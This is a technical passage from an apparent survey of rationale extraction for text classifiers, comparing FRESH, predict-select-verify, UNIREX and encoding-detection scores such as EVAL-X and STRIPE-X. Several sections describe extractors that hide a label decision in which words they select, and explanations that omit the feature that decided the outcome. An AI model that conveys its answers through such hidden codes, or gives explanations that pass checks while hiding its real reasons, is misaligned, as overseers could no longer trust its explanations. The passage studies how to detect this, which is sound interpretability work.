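The one-word edits described in the previous section give some reason to doubt that people could come to understand an extractor by watching what it does. Zheng and colleagues tried these edits on two jointly trained systems, but not on FRESH. When an edit changed the rationale, usually only one or two words entered or left it. In the newer system, these words were often five or more words away from the edit. The changes were also spread over most of the sentences, so a few unusually sensitive sentences do not explain them.

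This instability is only weak evidence for hidden decisions. The study counted only edits that left the predicted label unchanged. If the extractor used a simple code with one pattern per label, the pattern should have stayed the same after those edits. The changes could come from a more complicated code, in which many patterns stand for one label, but they could also come from an erratic extractor with no code.

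The graduate students in the user study answered 20 questions. Each question showed one pair of sentences with two possible selections, and the students had to pick the real one. They got 45 of 80 answers right, when guessing would give about 40. Some cited grammar or unusual wording as their reason, and others wrote that they had mostly guessed. With 80 answers, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from roughly 45% to 67%, so they may have understood the selections slightly, but certainly not well. They had also seen only ten examples beforehand, and the questions concerned small details of the selection. People might find it easier to predict whether an extractor will pick praise or criticism.

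### What separate training rules out

*This Reads Like That* (2023), one of several works that attribute hidden decisions to joint training, summarises Jacovi and Goldberg's objection as one to training the extractor and predictor end to end. If that were the whole problem, FRESH would avoid it, because its extractor is finished before predictor training begins and gets no signal from the predictor.

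There is strong evidence that joint training can lead the extractor to make the decision itself. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a joint system called L2X on images of handwritten digits and allowed its extractor to show the predictor only one pixel. The predictor identified 96% of the digits. One pixel contains almost no information about which digit it comes from, so the extractor must have recognised the digit and passed on the answer through its choice of pixel. Jethani and colleagues also prove that an optimal joint system selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are no more labels than input features, and the training penalises longer selections.

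They attribute the problem to co-adaptation. As the extractor starts to select certain pixels more often for certain digits, the predictor learns to associate those pixels with those digits, and training then pushes the extractor to select them more consistently.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) proves a related result, that the usual training objective can favour explanations that omit the most important feature, as in the review about Iran. In the paper's example, ice-cream sales depend only on whether the temperature reaches 25°C. A joint system can hide the temperature on every warm day by setting it to zero. The predictor learns that a zero means warm weather, and the explanation for those days omits the only feature that had any effect. The paper also derives a minimum for how often a system can make such omissions without being penalised.

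FRESH blocks several of these routes. The extractor and predictor can't develop a code together, because the extractor never learns how the predictor responds. In the standard version, the length of the rationale is a fixed share of the text, so the rule that keeps one word for positive and two for negative is impossible. (The dataset-wide budget lets the length vary again, and so may the optional tagger, unless the program cuts its output to a set length.)

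Fixing the length alone would not stop the extractor from encoding a label in its choice of words. There are 120 ways to keep three words out of ten, or eight if the words have to be adjacent, and two of these are enough to encode two labels. But the FRESH predictor also receives less information about the mask than L2X's predictor does. L2X sets the unselected pixels to zero and leaves the selected one in place, so its position is obvious. FRESH joins the kept words together without gaps. The input "thin acting superb" does not directly show that these were the fourth, seventh and ninth words. The network in Jacovi and Goldberg's first test received the complete mask, so it had information that the FRESH predictor mostly lacks.

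### Why the channel stays open in FRESH

The label can still reach the extractor through the support model, which learned the task from labelled texts and whose scores determine the selection. Jacovi and Goldberg object to any system whose extractor is exposed to the task in training, including FRESH. When the scores are attention weights, for example, the marker's vector may already point towards "positive" by the layer from which FRESH takes them, and this may affect which words get the largest weights. The scores would then partly reflect a decision that the support model had already made.

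The disguised system of Zheng and colleagues is built in the same order as FRESH: a full-text classifier, then a rule that keeps a fixed number of words, then a new classifier trained on those words. It has no joint training, and every rationale is three words long, so neither defence excludes it. Its rule is designed to use the predicted label, whereas FRESH's rule uses only the scores.

How much protection this gives depends on the kind of score. Attention weights and the gradient score in FRESH have no sign, so a word that counts strongly against the predicted label can rank as high as one that supports it. In the invented scores for the running example, "thin" came second, and the three-word rationale included it. Other attribution methods can produce signed scores, which are positive for words that raise the output for the predicted label. A program that keeps the words with the highest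 signed scores selects words that favor the support model's prediction and drops words that count against it. Mixed reviews would then reach the predictor as pure praise or pure criticism, much as they do under the disguised rule.

The order of training also matters. Jethani and colleagues propose a method called REAL-X, which also trains its two parts separately but starts with the predictor, using random selections of features, and trains the extractor afterwards. Ellinson and colleagues credit this order with avoiding leaks, because the predictor cannot learn what the extractor's choices stand for. The FRESH predictor, by contrast, trains only on the extractor's choices. If "superb" is weak evidence in full reviews but the extractor tends to keep it only in positive ones, the predictor will learn to treat it as strong evidence, by the same arithmetic as with "disappointed", even though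 the extractor was never rewarded for selecting the word this way.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reports an experiment with an extractor that had no incentive to help prediction. The result supports the view that selection can create a link between a piece of text and a label even when that link is absent from the full texts.

An experiment on images gives striking evidence that attribution scores alone can reveal the label. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) used standard attribution methods to score the pixels of small photographs in ten classes, then turned the scores into masks. A network trained on the masks alone, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy with the most revealing method, compared with 85% on the full images. As in FRESH, the masks came from a classifier that had already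 been trained, not from an extractor trained together with a predictor.

This does not carry over directly to text. An image mask that follows the outline of a ship is practically a picture of a ship, but a list of kept word positions has no such shape. Rong and colleagues also show that a mask helps a retrained classifier only as far as the classifier can recover it from the input. When they filled the removed pixels with one fixed value, a small network could tell filled pixels from original ones almost without error. In FRESH, the predictor would have to reconstruct the mask from hints such as a capital letter or a broken phrase. The extractor's choice of words therefore probably reveals more of its decision than their positions do, and Jacovi and Goldberg's mask test does not measure what that choice reveals.

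FRESH's accuracy gives a rough idea of how much of the support model's decision reaches the predictor through the rationale. If all of it did, the predictor could do about as well as a full-text model, as the second classifier does in the one-word and two-word system. On SST, it scored .09 below the full-text model in the 2020 experiments, so a good part of the decision was lost. On Movies, it scored only .01 below. Either a rationale with ample evidence or a nearly complete hidden decision would produce that result, and we can't tell from accuracy which one did.

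An extractor that never had access to the task could not encode a decision about it in the text it selects. Jacovi and Goldberg consider such an extractor hard to build and knew of no system that had one. They recommend that the full-text model make its decision explicitly before any text is selected.

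## The view that the full-text model should decide first and the rationale be checked against it

Jacovi and Goldberg call their alternative predict-select-verify. One full-text model does all the classifying, and its label stands whatever happens afterwards. If $m$ is that model, $x$ the text and $z$ a mask, the steps are:

1. The model predicts a label from the whole text, $\hat{y} = m(x)$.
2. An extractor proposes a mask $z$.
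3. The model labels the proposed rationale, which passes only if $m(z \odot x) = \hat{y}$.

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of .92 for "The plot is thin but the acting is superb throughout". To check a rationale, the program puts a placeholder where each hidden word was and runs the model again. With invented results:

| Candidate rationale | Probability of "positive" | Label | Check |
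|---|---|---|---|
| plot is thin | .10 | negative | fails |
| thin acting superb | .55 | positive | passes |
| acting is superb | .94 | positive | passes |

"Plot is thin" fails the check as a rationale for a positive label because the model classifies those words as negative. "Thin acting superb" passes, although the probability of the positive label falls from .92 on the full text to .55 on the rationale, which looked poor under the sufficiency formulas. The check depends only on which label is most probable, so with two labels any probability above .50 is enough.

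### Why the model also trains on masked text

The same model has to handle both whole texts and texts with most of their words hidden. Jacovi and Goldberg chose BERT partly because it was originally trained to fill in hidden words. But ordinary classification training uses only whole texts, so the check might fail just because the input is unfamiliar. They therefore add randomly masked texts to the classification training, much as Hase and colleagues did.

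Zheng and colleagues object that masked sentences are unlike the model's training data, so its predictions on them may be arbitrary. Training the model on masked text lessens this concern. But Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, point out that random masking gives no guidance on which words to hide or how many, and may hide the critical ones. A masked training copy of our example could keep only "the plot is thin" and still have the label "positive", which would teach the model something false.

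### How much accuracy selecting first costs

Users of predict-select-verify get the full-text model's label, so showing them a rationale does not reduce accuracy, apart from any small loss from training on masked text. Jacovi and Goldberg note that people can highlight the reasons for a decision without deciding any worse. They add that some users, such as a patient seeking life-saving advice, may need a model that is both accurate and interpretable.

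They express the cost of selecting first as a percentage increase in error over a full-text model. On SST, FRESH's F1 is .81 and the full-text model's is .90. If one treats the shortfall from 1 as the error, it rises from .10 to .19:

$$\frac{.19 - .10}{.10} = .90 = 90\%$$

The table compares the increases that Jacovi and Goldberg list for FRESH with those obtained by applying the same calculation to the F1 scores that Jain and colleagues published.

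| Dataset | Listed increase in error | F1, full text to FRESH | Increase from these F1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 90% | .90 to .81 | 90% |
| AGNews | 50% | .94 to .91 | 50% |
| Movies | 20% | .95 to .94 | 20% |
| Evidence Inference | 9.8% | .73 to .68 | 18.5% |
| MultiRC | 0% | .68 to .67 | 3.1% |

The last two rows don't match. A 9.8% increase in error would fit a fall in score from .59 to .55, so Jacovi and Goldberg may have used an earlier set of results with a weaker full-text model. Either way, their figures for these two datasets understate the loss in the published scores.

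Relative error also makes losses look large when the full-text model is very good. The 20% increase in error on Movies is one point of F1, or about two reviews in a test set of 200. Evidence Inference loses five points, but its percentage increase is slightly lower. Relative error is still a reasonable measure for someone who has to deal with the wrong decisions, and on SST the errors nearly double.

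The 90% figure varies between versions of FRESH. With Chrysostomou and Aletras's improved support model, the predictor reached .87 on SST against .91 for the full text, a 44% increase in error. In *UNIREX*'s rerun, FRESH labelled only 78.8% of the SST sentences correctly, against 93.8% for the full-text model, so errors more than tripled. That rerun took its attribution scores from a rough, three-step version of integrated gradients, which probably lowered FRESH's accuracy. The loss on SST therefore depends heavily on the scoring method, but it is considerable in all of these results.

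Jacovi and Goldberg list much smaller increases on SST for the joint systems, 22.7% for Lei and colleagues' and 3.3% for Bastings and colleagues'. They caution that the underlying networks differ, so these figures don't show that FRESH is the worst of the three. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, where all the systems used BERT, the increase for Lei and colleagues' system was 160%.

### Evidence for a decision already made

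When the full-text model decides first, the extractor also cannot affect the decision, because the label is set before the extractor selects any text. This rules out Trojan explanations and dominant selectors.

The order of prediction and selection also determines whether a reader should take the rationale as a summary or as evidence. In Jacovi and Goldberg's view, a select-first system can guarantee neither reading. Predict-select-verify guarantees that the rationale is evidence, because the extractor chooses words that support the label after the model has decided, and the model gives the same label when it has only those words. A summary would hardly make sense for some tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because a person needs the details that a summary would drop.

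When the full-text model decides first, the extractor can't influence the decision, but it can still leave out the main reason for it. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that a passing rationale contains everything the model used. Suppose a full-text model labels their invented film review negative because it mentions Iran. If 60% of the reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, the model may well predict "negative" from that word alone. "Disappointed" then passes the check, and the user doesn't learn that "Iran" affected the decision.

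Many rationales can also pass the check. The ten-word example has 1,023 possible selections of at least one word. If the model answers "positive" whenever "superb" is visible and "thin" is hidden, 256 of them pass, including "The superb" and "is superb throughout". The whole sentence always passes. The check gives no reason to prefer one of these over another, and Jacovi and Goldberg accept that a passing rationale may be useless. They doubt that the word "nice" alone would be meaningful evidence about the book holder, even in their own scheme.

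### Choosing a rationale by contrast

Their way of choosing among the passing rationales comes from research on how people explain things. Someone who asks why an event happened usually has an alternative in mind. "Because he was thirsty" explains why a person drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

The user therefore names a label that the model did not give, and marks the words that seem to support it. If the model doesn't give the user's label from those words alone, the user learns that the model does not read them that way. If it does, the program looks for the smallest enlargement that brings back the original label. With $z$ for the user's mask and $c$ for the model's label on the full text, the result is

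$$z_c = \underset{z' \supset z,\ m(z' \odot x) = c}{\arg\min}\ |z'|$$

Suppose a user thinks the example sentence is negative and marks "plot is thin". The model also classifies these words alone as negative. If adding "superb" changes the prediction to positive, the user learns that the model treats "plot is thin" as negative evidence but gives more weight to "superb".

In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's real examples, the model had classed a business story about a fault in Siemens mobile phones as science and technology. Without its headline, the model labelled the story correctly. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to restore the mistake. This helps a developer see which words to investigate. But Jacovi and Goldberg picked the examples to illustrate the method and didn't measure how often it helps.

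They search by brute force, which is practical when one extra word is enough. Finding the smallest passing rationale from scratch is much harder. Bassan and colleagues prove that for a common class of neural networks the problem is NP-complete, even when a fixed placeholder replaces the hidden words, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Guaranteeing a size close to the smallest is also NP-hard. Practical methods therefore aim for a fairly short rationale rather than the smallest one.

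### The case for selecting first anyway

Zheng and colleagues agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that the problem is an extractor nobody understands, but they reach the opposite conclusion about which step should come first. They want the extractor to be an "unbiased evidence collector" that highlights everything relevant to any of the labels, so that the classifier can then weigh that evidence. If the label is already decided, nothing leads the extractor to include "thin". *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) supports selecting first with an analogy to physics, where nobody could work out a formula without first identifying mass and distance as the variables that matter.

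The analogy describes how a person reaches an answer, and a model may not reach its answers that way. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps one word for "positive" and two for "negative". That system selects before it predicts, so the order alone doesn't make the extractor unbiased. Until someone builds an extractor with no access to the task, an openly one-sided rationale seems better than one that only looks impartial. A user who needs the evidence on both sides can still fairly complain, and the contrastive procedure only partly addresses that complaint.

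### Training the model to pass the check

Bassan and colleagues build the check into training, in a method they call sufficient subset training. One network gives each text a label and each word a score, and the words that score above a threshold form the rationale. A second pass through the network then labels the rationale. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

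$L_{\text{pred}}$ rewards correct labels on full texts, $L_{\text{faith}}$ rewards giving the same label from the rationale, and $L_{\text{card}}$ penalises long rationales.

On IMDB film reviews, a BERT model trained this way kept 29% of the words on average and predicted the same label from them as from the full review 98.1% of the time. Its accuracy on full reviews fell by 0.89 points. On SNLI, the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, it kept 39% of the words and predicted the same label 95.9% of the time, while its accuracy fell by 0.32 points. These rationales have to preserve the label when placeholders replace the removed words. When random words replaced them instead, the model needed about half of each text.

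SIS, which searches for a rationale after ordinary training, did nearly as well on IMDB. There, 97.9% of its rationales passed, and they were shorter, averaging 22.6% of the words. SIS took about 15 seconds per review, while the trained network took about a thousandth of a second. On SNLI, only 49.3% of its rationales passed, but they were much shorter, at 12.7% of the words.

*UNIREX*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2022, trains for more goals at once. It combines a full-text model with an extractor and optimises accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility together:

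$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p \mathcal{L}_{\text{plaus}}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the full text, and the last compares the extractor's scores with human highlights. If $\text{CE}$ is the model's loss on the true label, $r$ the rationale, and $m_s$ and $m_c$ fixed margins, the middle terms are

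$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = \max\big(-m_s,\ \text{CE}(r) - \text{CE}(x)\big) + m_s$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = \max\big(-m_c,\ \text{CE}(x) - \text{CE}(x \setminus r)\big) + m_c$$

The model therefore does better in training if it classifies the rationale well and the rest of the text badly. The margins limit how much it can gain from either. The program averages both terms over rationales of five lengths, from 1% to 50% of the text. For a new text, the model predicts from all the words, and the extractor then supplies a rationale. *UNIREX* doesn't reject rationales that change the label, though a user could easily add that step.

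The table shows the version in which the model and extractor share most of their network. The ordinary full-text model's rationales come from integrated gradients. CoS-E consists of common-sense questions with five possible answers. Classification scores are accuracy for SST and CoS-E and macro F1 for the other datasets. A lower sufficiency drop is better.

| Dataset | Full-text model | *UNIREX* | FRESH | Sufficiency drop, full-text model | Sufficiency drop, *UNIREX* |
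|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 93.8 | 93.7 | 78.8 | .258 | .113 |
| Movies | 95.3 | 94.8 | 94.0 | .219 | .213 |
| CoS-E | 63.6 | 62.1 | 24.8 | .378 | .424 |
| MultiRC | 69.8 | 69.2 | 64.5 | .222 | .171 |
| e-SNLI | 90.8 | 90.6 | 72.9 | .414 | .356 |

*UNIREX* stays within 1.5 points of the full-text model on every dataset, while FRESH does little better than guessing on CoS-E. Comprehensiveness improved on all five datasets, but sufficiency improved clearly only on SST and got worse on CoS-E.

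*UNIREX* reports a 32.9% gain over the strongest competitor as its main result, with a combined score of .82 against .62. The score scales each measure from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, then averages across faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy. The competitor is the select-first system from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, with training on human highlights added. It scored higher than *UNIREX* on faithfulness on every dataset and about the same on plausibility. Its faithfulness score was helped by a sufficiency drop of zero, presumably because its predictor receives only the rationale. *UNIREX*'s lead therefore comes from accuracy, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point that selecting first reduces accuracy but doesn't show that *UNIREX*'s rationales are more faithful.

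In a study with 50 SST sentences, people used the highlights to guess what the model had predicted. They were right 83.6% of the time with a version of *UNIREX* and 41.2% with that competitor. In one case the competitor highlighted "bad" and "ridiculous", as a person would, but predicted "positive". However, people who guessed the true label without highlights were right 92% of the time, so the task was easy and highlights could mislead people more than help them.

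Training of this kind changes the model as well as the rationale. In one experiment, *UNIREX* trained the model to fit human highlights and reached a comprehensiveness of .232. When it inverted the highlights, so that the words people had left unmarked counted as important, the score was .242. The model seems to have learned to depend on whichever words were marked as important in training. The inverted rationales may then describe that model correctly, but they are weak evidence about a model trained only on the labels. Sufficient subset training carries a related risk. Because the network is trained on its own selections, it could learn to use the choice of words as a code for its answer and pass the check that way, even though the label itself still comes from the full text.

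### Searching for a mask without changing the model

Input-mask optimisation avoids this by leaving the classifier alone. Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, start from an ordinary trained model and search for a good mask for one text at a time. During the search, each mask value $\lambda_i$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the program blends the word's vector with that of an uninformative padding token $b$:

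$$\tilde{x} = \lambda \cdot x + (1-\lambda) \cdot b \qquad \tilde{x}^{c} = (1-\lambda) \cdot x + \lambda \cdot b$$

The mask produces two inputs, one with the rationale and one with everything else. The program adjusts the mask by gradient descent so that the model gives the chosen label a high score on the rationale and a low score on the rest. One penalty keeps the mask small, and another makes neighbouring words take similar values, which favours phrases over scattered words.

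On the Movies reviews, deleting the highest-scoring words lowered the model's confidence by .518 on average, while keeping only those words lowered it by .028. Without the part of the objective that concerns the remaining text, the drop from deleting the words fell to .304, so looking only for a rationale that passes the check leaves out relevant words. The masks matched human highlights better than the other attribution methods compared. Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random orders and records how the output changes, did better on both faithfulness measures. Deleting its highest-scoring words lowered confidence by .728, and keeping only those words raised it by .015.

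The search takes hundreds of passes through the model, or two to three minutes per text. It can also exploit quirks in how a network responds to strange blended inputs. The smooth masks and added noise are meant to prevent this.

Brinner and Zarrieß later trained a network that outputs its label and masks in a single pass. It learns to classify only from whole texts. Training feeds the masked texts back through the network to judge the masks, but doesn't update the network to classify those texts better, so the rationales have to adapt to the classifier. On Movies, its F1 was .975, compared with .965 for an ordinary classifier and .930 for a select-first system in the style of Lei and colleagues. Brinner and Zarrieß attributed the gain over the ordinary classifier to chance. Comprehensiveness rose to .851, slightly better than Shapley sampling, and the sufficiency drop was −.029, equal to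 Shapley sampling. On 954 abstracts about invasive species, which are harder to classify, comprehensiveness was again the best of all the methods, but the sufficiency drop of .088 was worse than for several older methods.

Work on select-first systems has continued alongside these methods. *Learn from A Rationalist* tries to recover lost accuracy by having a small system learn from the rationales of a larger one. In its example, the small system misclassified a film review that criticised a television adaptation, but labelled it correctly after learning from the larger system's selections.

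## Does accuracy on rationales show that the selected words suffice?

A FRESH predictor often does almost as well as a full-text model, but this does not by itself show that the selected words contain nearly all the evidence. The predictor learns only from words that the extractor chose, and the choice can carry information that the words lack. In the invented reviews containing "disappointed", for example, the word was stronger evidence of a negative label in the rationales than in the full texts.

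Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a definition. An explanation encodes if, given the selected words, the label still depends on the fact that the extractor selected them. In symbols,

$$y \not\perp\!\!\!\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

Here $v$ is a set of positions in the text, $x_v$ the words at those positions, and $a$ their values. $E_v$ is 1 if the extractor selects exactly those positions and 0 otherwise, and the crossed symbol means "is not independent of". The explanation encodes if this dependence holds for selections with nonzero probability. For "disappointed", the chance of a negative label is .90 when the extractor selects the word and .50 when it doesn't (75 of the other 150 reviews).

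An explanation encodes when the selected words leave it uncertain whether the extractor would select them, and knowing that it did changes the odds of the label. An extractor that chooses between two phrases by coin toss meets the first condition but not the second, so it doesn't encode. The unstable selections that Zheng and colleagues found are therefore not evidence of encoding by themselves. If an explanation doesn't encode, a reader can take the selected words at face value, because they predict the label equally well whether or not the extractor picked them.

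### A deciding bit that never appears

Puli and colleagues give an example small enough to work out by hand. The input is three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each set by a fair coin. The label is also a bit, which equals $a$ with probability .9 when $c$ is 1 and equals $b$ with probability .9 when $c$ is 0. The extractor shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, and it never shows $c$.

A classifier trained on the shown bit can simply copy it:

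$$P(y = \text{shown bit}) = \underbrace{.5 \times .9}_{c=1} + \underbrace{.5 \times .9}_{c=0} = .90$$

No classifier can beat .90 even with all three bits, because the label departs from the relevant bit a tenth of the time. But suppose someone knows only that $a$ is 1, and not that the extractor picked it:

$$P(y = 1 \mid a = 1) = \underbrace{.5 \times .9}_{c=1} + \underbrace{.5 \times .5}_{c=0} = .70$$

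The second term uses .5 because the label then follows $b$, which is independent of $a$. The difference between .70 and .90 comes entirely from $c$, and a reader of the explanation would not know that $c$ exists.

The extractor in this example has not decided the label, because it uses only $c$, which alone predicts the label no better than chance. An extractor can encode through the hidden decisions that worried Jacovi and Goldberg, but it can also encode by selecting the part of the input that is informative about the label, without predicting the label itself.

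Jethani and colleagues call inputs like $c$ control-flow features and give a medical example. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, doctors should examine cardiac imaging. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that shows only the X-ray omits the blood test that made it relevant. The word "but" could play this role in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb throughout". If an extractor keeps "superb" rather than "thin" because "superb" comes after "but", the one-word rationale omits the reason for that choice.

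### Retraining on the words removed or the words kept

ROAR ("remove and retrain") tests an explanation by masking the features it marks as important, training a new classifier on what is left, and measuring its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues proposed it in 2019 to avoid testing a fixed model on unfamiliar masked inputs. In the three-bit example, masking the shown bit leaves $b$ and $c$ when the label follows $a$, and $a$ and $c$ when it follows $b$. Neither pair gives any information about the label, so accuracy falls from .90 to .50. This is the best possible ROAR score, even though the explanation omits $c$.

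Puli and colleagues prove this and extend the result to FRESH, but they describe FRESH incorrectly. Their proof treats it as a version of ROAR that deletes the selected features instead of masking them, then scores the remaining text. Jain and colleagues instead train and test the predictor "only on text provided by" the extractor. The conference abstract of *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* still lists FRESH among the scores that fail to rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones.

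The claim about FRESH is nevertheless correct, as the calculation of .90 shows. A FRESH predictor receives a single 1 or 0 and isn't told whether it was $a$ or $b$, but copying the bit is right 90% of the time in either case. The predictor is therefore as accurate as a classifier with the full input, so the rationale is perfect by the standard of retrained sufficiency. If rationales may contain only one bit, the test even favours encoding, because the predictor is only 70% accurate with an extractor that always shows $a$, which doesn't encode.

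A study with human readers would not reveal the problem either, because people who saw a 1 and had to guess the label would presumably guess 1, which would be right 90% of the time.

### An evaluator that can't learn the extractor's habits

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to detect encoding. It trains a separate classifier, the evaluator, on random parts of each input. A coin toss decides whether to keep each feature, and a mask token replaces the others. Training maximises

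$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \mathcal{B}(0.5)}\left[\log q(y \mid m(x,r);\eta)\right]$$

where $r$ is the list of coin tosses, $m(x,r)$ the masked input, and $\eta$ the evaluator's parameters. The tosses ignore the content of the input, so the presence of a feature gives no hint about the label. A perfectly trained evaluator outputs the true probability of the label given any subset of features. On seeing $a = 1$ and nothing else, it would output .70.

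REAL-X applies the same principle by training its predictor on random selections. Jethani and colleagues compared it with three jointly trained systems on handwritten digits. L2X is the system that identified digits from one pixel, INVASE penalises long selections, and BASE-X uses the same optimisation method as REAL-X but trains its selector and predictor together.

| System | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
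|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set, would score about the same as L2X's 11.4%. Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X is more informative because they differ mainly in joint training. Under EVAL-X, BASE-X lost 36 points and REAL-X lost 7. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the four systems' selections on 50 of those X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08.

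EVAL-X is less suited to short rationales than these results suggest. Its evaluator trains on inputs that keep about half their features, so it almost never trains on a single pixel out of 784. Some of L2X's drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar input, though a single pixel would not be expected to identify a digit anyway. This mismatch between training and test inputs could matter more for text. FRESH keeps about six words of a 30-word news item, but random selection during training would leave six or fewer in only about one in 1,400 such texts. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X gave similar results to separate models trained on each subset, but this check is practical only for a limited number of subsets. Puli and colleagues reduce the mismatch by training their evaluator on the selections an explanation method makes.

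### When an encoding explanation passes EVAL-X

A well-trained evaluator can still give an encoding explanation a good score. EVAL-X can be scored by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label. A perfect score is 0. For the three-bit extractor, the evaluator gives the shown value a probability of .70, and that value is correct 90% of the time, so the score is

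$$.9 \ln .7 + .1 \ln .3 \approx -.44$$

The same kind of calculation gives the other scores in this table.

| What the extractor shows | Encodes? | Accuracy after training on the shown bits | Accuracy after training on the rest (low is better) | EVAL-X log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the bit it points to | No | .90 | .50 | −.33 |
| Only the bit $c$ points to | Yes | .90 | .50 | −.44 |
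| Always $a$ | No | .70 | .70 | −.61 |
| Always $c$ | No | .50 | .70 | −.69 |

Both retraining tests give the first two explanations identical scores. EVAL-X scores them differently, and Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But in this example, an explanation must show two bits to reach that score. If the extractor may show only one, the encoding explanation has the highest score available. FRESH always imposes a length limit of this kind.

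Scoring EVAL-X by accuracy hides even the small loss. The evaluator assigns the shown value a probability of .70, so it predicts that value as the label and is right 90% of the time, the same as with all three bits. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding explanations achieved the best possible scores on both accuracy and a measure of how well the evaluator ranked the inputs. EVAL-X accuracy detected the encoding in L2X's explanations because one pixel is nearly useless without the code. It can miss an explanation whose shown features are real evidence but weaker than they appear.

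Hsia and colleagues built explanations for film reviews in the Movies dataset by taking a model's predicted label and choosing words according to how strongly they are associated with labels. Much like the disguised system of Zheng and colleagues, this procedure uses only the model's predicted labels. Yet with only ten tokens per review, the explanations reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, above the cutoff for flagging an explanation as encoding. A second method, based on majority voting, passed the cutoff starting at 50 tokens.

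The length limit also causes problems for REAL-X. In Jethani and colleagues' simulations, which penalised long selections but set no fixed limit, REAL-X selected the control-flow feature every time, while the joint systems selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. When Puli and colleagues allowed REAL-X only one feature, it made the same choice as the encoding extractor on at least 80% of the simulated inputs. REAL-X's training keeps the predictor from learning a code, but the extractor can still base its choice on a feature it doesn't select.

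### Charging explanations for what they encode

Puli and colleagues propose a score, STRIPE-X, that subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X log-likelihood:

$$\phi(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\left[I(E_v; y \mid x_v = a)\right]$$

$$\text{STRIPE-X}_\alpha(e) = \text{EVAL-X}(e) - \alpha\,\phi(e)$$

The average in the first line is over the extractor's selections. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much less uncertain the label becomes once we know whether the extractor selected these features. $I$ is zero if the explanation doesn't encode.

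In the three-bit example, the uncertainty about the label given $a = 1$ is .611 nats (natural-log units). Knowing that the extractor selected $a$ reduces it to .325, and knowing that it did not raises it to .693. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is .509 and $\phi$ is .611 − .509 = .102. With $\alpha = 20$, the value that Puli and colleagues use throughout, the encoding explanation scores −.44 − 2.04 = −2.48, far below even the extractor that always shows $c$.

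To estimate $\phi$ for a real system, a researcher trains a second model to predict from the shown features whether the extractor would select them. It predicts this once with the label and once without it. If the label improves the prediction, the extractor's choice of features contains information about the label that the features themselves don't.

An explanation that doesn't encode always scores at least as high as a classifier that ignores the input, which gets −.69 when two labels are equally common, so a lower score is a sign of encoding. Puli and colleagues prove that, for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, the non-encoding one ranks higher if $\alpha$ is large enough. They assume that uncertainty about the label is finite and that the probabilities are known exactly.

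The required $\alpha$ depends on the pair, and no single value is guaranteed to work for all pairs. With two equally common labels and $\alpha = 20$, any explanation that encodes more than about .035 nats scores below −.69, but one with a weaker code can stay above it. A larger $\alpha$ would detect more of these codes but also magnify errors in the estimate of $\phi$. Errors in the evaluator matter too. If it happened to predict "positive" from a lone comma and "negative" from a lone full stop, an extractor that used those marks as a code would get perfect scores.

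STRIPE-X would also rank a rule that always keeps the first word of a review above an informative rationale with a little encoding, because the rule doesn't encode. The score is therefore more useful for detecting encoding than for judging which explanation is better.

In the main image experiment, each picture combined two coloured patches with two animal photographs. The colour determined which photograph gave the label, dog or cat. Higher scores are better in every column.

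| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photo it points to | No | .69 | −.34 | −.38 |
| Always the same photo | No | .59 | −.61 | −.61 |
| A colour patch whose position signals the label | Yes | .51 | −.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the predicted label | Yes | .69 | −.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the photo the colour points to | Yes | .69 | −.41 | −.87 |

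ROAR gives two of the encoding explanations the same score as the best explanation, and EVAL-X ranks those two above the non-encoding explanation that always shows the same photo. STRIPE-X scores every encoding explanation below −.69 and both non-encoding explanations above it. Puli and colleagues chose $\alpha = 20$ because it separated explanations they already knew to be encoding from known non-encoding ones, so the separation partly reflects that choice. When limited to one patch, REAL-X made the same selection as the explanation in the last row on every image.

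### Explanations written by a language model

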